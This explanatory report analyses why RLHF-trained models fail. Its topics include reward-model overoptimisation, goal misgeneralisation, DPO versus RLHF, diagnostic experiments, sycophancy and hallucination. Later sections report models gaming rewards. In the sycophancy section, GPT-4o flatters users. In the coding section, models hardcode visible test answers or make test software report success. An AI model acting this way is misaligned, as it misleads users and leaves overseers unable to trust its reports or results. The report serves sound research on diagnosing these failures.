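A reward model trained on a finite sample of comparisons will overrate some responses, and training the policy against it makes those responses more likely. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed.

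*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers and supplied the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and optimised against them either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which samples n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

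Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d · (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β log d)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the benefit fades. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 148 samples. By d = 4, or roughly 24 million samples, the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

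Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, even the larger reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

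Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy then has a gold reward 1 above average, on average. The expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score, at half the rate. For it to fall, the noise must depend on the gold reward or have a different distribution, such as the heavy-tailed one that Kwa and colleagues studied.

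Later work found overoptimisation without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate medical benchmark after about 240 steps. Its benchmark score then fell while the proxy reward kept rising to 72%.

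The shape of such a curve isn't enough to identify its cause. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that differs from the true reward only by a constant never causes a fall, because it ranks all responses correctly. Other errors can make the true reward fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions whose accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose. The model's KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01. By the end of training, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. Whether more data would help depends on whether the proxy rewarded jargon by accident or because the people who defined it favoured jargon.

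### How much does more data help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy may use, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

√(min{log M, K}).

Their derivation treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N such draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and every response outside them has only an average expected reward. This limits the gain however the engineers use the data. The KL limit has a similar effect, because picking the best of N samples produces a divergence of about log N.

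More data therefore helps without limit, but very slowly. If the comparisons cover 1,000 responses relevant to a prompt, the gain is at most about 3.7 standard deviations. Doubling that maximum would take a trillion responses. The formula also implies that the KL limit should grow like log M, because a tighter limit would waste data and a looser one would risk overoptimisation.

Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so the assumption of independence is too pessimistic. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

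Engineers can also improve the data by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, then retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, as the reward model came closer to the true preferences.

According to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, retraining a reward model can reinforce its errors because standard training ignores the policy's influence on the reward model's training data. The policy's responses determine the next training set, so a policy that exploits an error also changes what the reward model learns. In experiments with small networks, retraining was particularly likely to reinforce errors when the reward model was too limited to represent the true utility. This would explain why new data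 doesn't always help. A flexible reward model can correct an error once it sees examples, but a limited one may only be able to replace it with another error.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also fail even when the reward is correct and training maximises it almost perfectly. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, an agent would avoid the enemies, run to the end of the level and miss the coin.

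"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so more such levels can't distinguish them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that had the same problem after training on 100,000 different levels. The agent needs levels where the two goals lead to different places. In the 2021 experiments, agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a little variety could be enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

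The failure comes from the data rather than the reward, as with the red doors in the maze. To fix it, engineers need to know which features of the training data to vary. In CoinRun this is obvious after the failure, but a chatbot's training data may contain thousands of features that happen to correlate with reward.

Another approach is to let the agent detect a change. The agent in *CoinRun* kept learning on the new levels without any reward there, and the paper reports that it generalised to pursuing the coin. This still requires access to the new situations, but nobody has to judge them.

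### Why DPO and RLHF part company

With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution over responses. The reward implied by the policy, β·log(π/π_ref), can then match any reward function up to a constant for each prompt.

Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so they can express only some reward functions this way. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that if the true reward isn't one of these, DPO picks the one whose predicted choices come closest to people's real choices. DPO gives more weight to the pairs that people compare more often. RLHF learns the reward separately, then looks for the best policy available.

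Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, like A, B and C at the start of this report. The starting model gives all three equally often, but the policy has only one parameter, θ, and gives them in the proportions

e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1.

Making A more likely therefore makes B less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO tries to match the reward gap of 1 between them, which requires βθ = 1. A positive θ raises A at the expense of B, the best response. The results for β = 1 are as follows:

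| Method | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Exact optimum, unrestricted policy | 24% | 67% | 9% | 2.58 |
| RLHF, restricted policy | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
| DPO, restricted, mostly A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, restricted, mostly A against B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

DPO has made the policy worse than the starting model, despite unlimited data and exact optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't do this. The starting model has no KL penalty, so a policy can only score higher on RLHF's objective if its average reward is higher. The other comparisons are rare, but unlimited data still contains an unlimited number of them, so their rarity doesn't affect RLHF.

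The problem in this example is an approximation error, because it disappears if the policy can set all three probabilities freely. Everyone agrees in this example, but when people disagree, the choice of comparison pairs can also change what a reward model learns, even if the model has unlimited capacity.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a repair that adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution. The guarantee applies when the KL penalty is strong, which keeps the policy near the starting model. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on exam questions. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

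### When the reward model is the weak part

RLHF loses its advantage if the reward model is also limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both find the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
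| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either may be better |

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter language model compared RLHF with a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains. When half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, RLHF did better. When the policy was unrestricted but only the last part of the reward model was trained, DPO did better.

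In practice, the policy may be more likely to fall short than the reward model, because its task is harder. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy writes one token at a time and has to choose each token according to how well every possible continuation would turn out. For example, one point for a correct answer is a simple reward, but a policy must be able to work out the answer to get that point every time.

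The harder task also takes more data. Shi and colleagues construct a case where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink roughly like k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n because the policy mixes the few relevant features with everything else that affects the next token. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. This gap is estimation error, and it exists even when both models can represent the right answer.

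Experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) suggest the same conclusion. Repeated rounds of DPO usually beat a single round, even when both start from the same comparisons. This may be because the policy learns from its own latest responses, but iterative DPO also uses a separate preference model to label those responses. This model predicted preferences more accurately than the one implicit in DPO's policy, even though both were trained on the same data from the same starting point. The separate model can extract more of the information in the comparisons, though it can't add any.

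### A bad starting model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods differ for another reason. They claim that the methods optimise the same objective if and only if the starting model isn't too strongly biased against the responses people prefer. For every comparison, the condition is

log(π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(rejected)) > −(reward gap)/β.

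Suppose the starting model gives the preferred response 1% of the time and the rejected one 99% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and β = 1. The left side is −4.6 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. RLHF multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e, which raises its probability to 2.7%. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO also minimises its loss by multiplying the odds by e, so it reaches the same 2.7%. Models trained with either method still give the rejected response 97% of the time.

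The "if and only if" is therefore wrong in this idealised setting, because the methods share an optimum whether or not the condition holds. The condition determines whether that optimum favours the preferred response. But Yang and colleagues are right that DPO's loss can improve while the policy still favours the rejected response. More capacity won't fix this, because the cause is the KL penalty, which is part of the proxy. Their remedy changes the objective by adding a constraint that encourages the policy to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one.

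### Do trained networks maximise reward?

Most of the theorems about bad rewards describe policies that are optimal or close to it. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, another essay from 2022, Turner objects that trained networks are not like this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a reward. The network doesn't have to represent the reward, let alone pursue it, and it can't learn from a reward it never receives. On this view, a theorem about reward maximisers may have little relevance to trained networks.

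Good evidence shows that training can stop far from the optimum. A reward model with low variance can make learning arbitrarily slow. The CoinRun agents earned the reward reliably in training, but they learned to run to the end of the level. Likelihood displacement moved chatbots away from what their trainers wanted because of how their word vectors happened to be arranged, which no theorem about the best policy would predict.

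The usual reply to Turner's objection is that stronger optimisation brings systems closer to the optimum, regardless of their internal workings. This is certainly true of best-of-n. As n grows, it selects the response with the highest proxy reward among those the starting model can produce, whether or not any network has a goal. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in gold reward with reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-n, changes the network. In Razin and colleagues' experiments on reward variance, inaccurate proxies helped at first, but with long enough training the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The model in *Rubric Dropout* also got worse the longer it trained. Theorems about optima predict the direction of these changes better than Turner's objection would suggest, even though none of these systems is known to have reached its optimum.

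A larger network isn't necessarily a stronger optimiser. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

The reply also works only for situations that training covers. The CoinRun agent was already close to optimal on its training levels, so more training on them would have done little to teach it to look for the coin. For goal misgeneralisation, Turner's question of what the network has learned matters more than how close it is to the optimum.

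Overoptimisation depends heavily on how close the model gets to the optimum, which engineers partly control. They commonly stop RLHF after a few passes through the data, before the true reward starts to fall. A network trained on a bad reward may be safe only because engineers stopped training before it maximised that reward.

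## How can an experiment show where a failure comes from?

A model that scores well in training but behaves badly in use may have a bad objective, too little data, too little capacity or a poor optimiser. Its behaviour alone rarely shows which of these caused the failure. Engineers can learn more by removing one possible cause, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the failure remains.

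### Four tests

| Test | If the failure disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a small version of the problem exactly | Training caused it | Suspect the objective or the model's capacity |
| Train on a known reward instead of a learned one | The learned reward caused it | Suspect the training of the policy |
| Change the optimiser | The first optimiser caused it | Suspect something both optimisers share |
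| Add data or enlarge the model, one at a time | Estimation or approximation error caused it | Suspect the objective or the kind of data |

When a problem has only a few possible responses, engineers can calculate the RLHF optimum from its formula without training a model. Shi and colleagues similarly began their comparison of RLHF and DPO by assuming exact optimisation, so any difference had to come from what the models could represent. But a small problem may leave out the cause of the failure. Likelihood displacement, for example, depends on how a model's word vectors are arranged, so a toy problem with a separate score for every response would not show it.

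The second test needs a reward that the engineers can treat as the truth, like the "gold" reward model that Gao and colleagues used to measure overoptimisation. If a policy does well when trained on the gold reward and badly when trained on a copy learned from comparisons, the failure comes from the copy. The test doesn't show whether more comparisons would improve the copy. Razin, Wang and colleagues found that training on a proxy can work better at first than training on the true reward, so the result can also depend on when training stops.

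For the third test, engineers can compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which leaves the network unchanged. If both methods produce the same bad responses, the cause is probably the reward or the starting model. If only reinforcement learning produces them, the training algorithm may be the cause, provided that both methods have raised the proxy reward by the same amount.

Adding more data is not enough if it is all of one kind, like the CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) chose data in a more targeted way. It found that a language model's failures in reinforcement learning clustered around a few phrases, and selected 35 million tokens of pretraining text containing them. To show that the phrases matter, rather than the extra training, engineers would also have to train on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

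*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, attributes most failed runs to the data, the reward, the evaluation, the links between software components, the infrastructure or the settings. It says the reward is the cause people most often overlook and the optimiser is rarely at fault. These claims rest on a practitioner's judgement rather than a count of failures. In the guide, the sign of a bad reward is that the training reward rises while performance on the real task falls, but a reward model trained on too few comparisons produces the same pattern. The guide also warns against trusting a gain of two percentage points from a single random seed, so each test needs several runs.

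### When the causes interact

Changing one thing at a time works best when the causes add up. Suppose a reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance, and a small model can't tell which answers it doesn't know. The share of questions that the model handles well might be:

| | Old reward | New reward with credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 60% |
| Large model | 60% | 90% |

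Engineers who start with the small model and the old reward see no benefit from changing either one alone, and may conclude that neither matters. If they start with the large model and the new reward, undoing either change loses the whole 30-point improvement, so they might credit each change with all of it. Testing all four combinations avoids both mistakes.

A real experiment suggests an interaction of this kind. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

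Some failures have a cause that the four tests are not designed to detect. *CoTrace* (2026) describes agents that worked in a computer terminal and never submitted an answer, because the prompt lacked part of the task template and the agents were working in the wrong directory. Every attempt scored zero, so the agents had nothing to learn from, and the failure looked like a limit on their ability. Allowing longer responses cut the share that ran out of space from 88% to zero, but the agents still submitted nothing. They began to earn rewards once the researchers fixed the prompt and the directory.

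A useful diagnosis predicts something that a rival diagnosis doesn't. *FARL* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing reinforcement learning tasks, gives the example of a robot that touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. If the reward encourages the robot to approach the object without keeping hold of it, a better reward should make the robot hold on for longer. If the robot's observations make it hard to learn where the target is, better observations should produce more movement towards the target.

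An improvement after a diagnosis doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model revised reward functions using feedback about what had gone wrong. Much of the benefit remained when the researchers removed the diagnosis of each run and kept only a fixed vocabulary of common failures.

### Splitting the loss of a reward model

For reward models, one such split is exact. A reward model calculates its reward from a list of features, its *representation*, so two responses with the same features must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues use this fact to divide the model's excess loss into two parts. The excess loss is how much the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of people's choices.

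Let p be the share of people who prefer one response to another, and let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. Then

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

The first term, the *embedding loss*, is the information that the representation discards. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how badly the rewards fit the preferences that the representation retains. The decomposition is exact because p averages to p_φ within each group of pairs with the same representation.

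Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2 two thirds of the time, 2 to 3 two thirds of the time, and 3 to 1 two thirds of the time. This is a Condorcet cycle. To fit it, the Bradley-Terry model needs a reward gap equal to the log-odds, log 2, for each pair. Around the cycle, the log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any reward function,

[r(1) − r(2)] + [r(2) − r(3)] + [r(3) − r(1)] = 0.

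No reward function can therefore fit all three comparisons. By symmetry, the best-fitting one gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. This adds 0.057 to the loss, using natural logarithms, for each pair of different responses. If engineers draw both responses at random, a third of the pairs compare a response with itself and add nothing, so the average increase is 0.038.

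Now suppose response 1 contains an example, response 2 cites a source and response 3 does both. A reward model that only detects examples has to give 1 and 3 the same reward. People prefer 1 to 2 two thirds of the time and 3 to 2 one third of the time, which averages to an even split between responses with an example and the one without. The model fits that split exactly by giving all three responses the same reward.

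| Features the model detects | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Examples and sources | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The richer representation recovers all the lost information, but this information reveals a cycle that no reward can fit. The problem in the first row looks like a lack of capacity, but adding capacity doesn't reduce the total. Engineers have to compare the totals across rows to find out how much adding capacity can help, because the split within a single row can mislead them.

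Dong and colleagues tested the split on three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi types (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As the size of the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, both for reward models and for the rewards implied by DPO policies. The sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate size.

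This last result needs another explanation. If a larger representation keeps all the features of a smaller one, the reward model can ignore the new features and do at least as well as before, so the best possible total can't rise. Overfitting might raise the total on new data, but the researchers calculated both terms for the real datasets from the full data. Imperfect fitting is a more likely cause. They fitted one reward per group of identical-looking responses by gradient descent with a shrinking step size. The problem is convex, so an exact solver could be used to check whether the rise is real.

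The agreement cost can also arise without disagreement between people. Raters who pick the better response 90% of the time, however much better it is, don't fit the Bradley-Terry model even if they all agree on the ranking. Dong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. Engineers could check this assumption by asking the same raters to repeat comparisons.

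Training the representation and the reward together may not find a good balance either. In a simulation, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds of fitting a reward and then shifting the responses towards higher rewards. Dong and colleagues prove that this process can settle only when every remaining response has the same reward. However, each round starts from the previous round's responses. Standard RLHF keeps the model close to a fixed starting model, so it can settle while rewards still differ.

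### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, even when the user is wrong. A model may also give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Engineers can separate these two causes by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion.

There is good evidence that human preferences contribute to sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. If raters consistently do this, the failure lies in the objective.

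In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how optimisation magnifies such a preference. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. The exact RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The optimised model therefore agrees 29% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1.

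The average reward doesn't always predict whether training will make agreement more or less common. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 5% get 3, so the average reward for agreeing is 0.15. With β = 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 15%. With β = 0.5, the few agreeing answers with a reward of 3 become likely enough to raise agreement to 42%. An experiment at a single strength of optimisation could therefore fail to show that a reward model causes sycophancy at another.

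Shapira and colleagues report that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. Such a penalty would reduce agreement whatever the cause, so its success would not show where the agreement comes from. Engineers could test whether raters are responsible by comparing how often raters favour agreement with how strongly the reward model does. If the reward model's preference is much stronger, the reward model may have learned agreement as a shortcut from too little data.

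The cause of the best-known failure in a deployed model is less clear. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

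This account points to the reward, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that in some cases memory makes sycophancy worse. Going back to the old model showed that the update caused the problem, but not which part of it did. Engineers would need to compare eight versions of the model to see the effect of every combination of the three changes.

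The case also shows why the standard for success has to be set first. Users in a small trial liked the new model and OpenAI's tests before release looked good, although none of the tests tracked sycophancy and some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The update succeeded by the standard of immediate approval but failed by OpenAI's published guidelines, which already discouraged sycophancy.

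### Confident false answers

Language models sometimes state a falsehood confidently when they could say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Part of the problem arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. It holds even if the training data contain no errors. A perfect predictor with unlimited error-free data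 would not make these mistakes, so they are estimation error.

Other false answers come from approximation error. An old type of language model chose each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model must be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete them.

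Neither explanation tells us why a model guesses after further training, when it could have learned to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame right-or-wrong grading. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is 30% sure expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing with confidence p has an expected score of

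p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 3 points. The model that is 30% sure has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing, so it should abstain.

If this score is the training reward, the objective is at fault. Larger models and more data would leave a model with fewer questions to guess at, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions will always be unanswerable. It also argues that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain.

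However, most of Kalai and colleagues' evidence is about benchmarks, not training rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so the grading could favour models that guess, but only indirectly.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides a more direct test by changing the reward. For short questions, it gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1 point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55.2% of questions in one benchmark and 27.5% in another. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2% in the first and from 49.4% to 60.9% in the second, while its overall accuracy fell slightly.

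This is good evidence that the reward can control guessing. But a model that always abstained would get the maximum score under the new reward, so the reward alone can't explain why this model kept answering. Something else, such as a KL penalty or incomplete training, must have kept it answering usefully.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, shows how grading can affect which methods developers adopt. Four models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. Right-or-wrong grading therefore favours the original model, while a penalty of 1 point per mistake favours the version that abstains, by 0.52 to 0.43. The other three models showed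 the same reversal. The experiment used only prompts, so it doesn't show that grading caused the models to guess.

Human raters' preferences could also explain why models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that fine-tuning can make a model's probabilities more extreme. To separate the effects of rewards and preferences, engineers could train copies of one model with right-or-wrong rewards, with human preferences, and with both, then compare how often each copy guesses. They would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, since the effect of rewarding abstention seems to depend on size.

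### Reward hacking in coding tasks

Coding models can often earn a reward by passing automatic tests, which may not require them to do what the user asked. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes leading models exploiting the test system or the tests they could see instead of completing the task. The survey treats these as examples from particular tasks, not as a measure of how common the problem is.

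Shapira and colleagues interpret a reward that favours bad behaviour as a failure of specification when the reward is supposed to track correctness directly, as with software tests. This is reasonable, but more tests can fix only some of these failures. Suppose a model writes a program that contains the answers to the visible tests and is right on 90% of other inputs. The program has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 new random tests. If the model instead makes the test software report success regardless of the result, the program will pass any number of tests.

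The first shortcut resembles estimation error, since it exploits a finite sample of tests and would disappear if the tests covered every input. The second comes from the objective, because the reward measures what the test software reports and not whether the program works. Engineers can distinguish them by retraining the model first with many new tests, and then with a test system it can't change.

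A finished model may take a shortcut for reasons other than the reward, even when the reward permits it. The model could have learned the shortcut from examples of cheating in its pretraining text, or it could have interpreted "make the tests pass" literally. It may also cheat only when it can't solve the problem honestly, in which case a more capable model might cheat less on the same tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly warns that the symptom of a proxy failure doesn't identify the mechanism on its own. The most direct way to check whether the reward is responsible is to train copies of the same starting model with and without the loophole and see whether only those trained with it learn to use it.

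Any such comparison depends on counting shortcuts correctly. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, an automatic detector of reward hacking raised false alarms in one of the simulated tasks. Engineers can do without a detector by including tasks with no honest solution, such as those where a test contradicts the instructions. Any program that passes must then have ignored the instructions or interfered with the test. But a model may behave differently when an honest solution exists, so the rate of cheating on these tasks is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary work.
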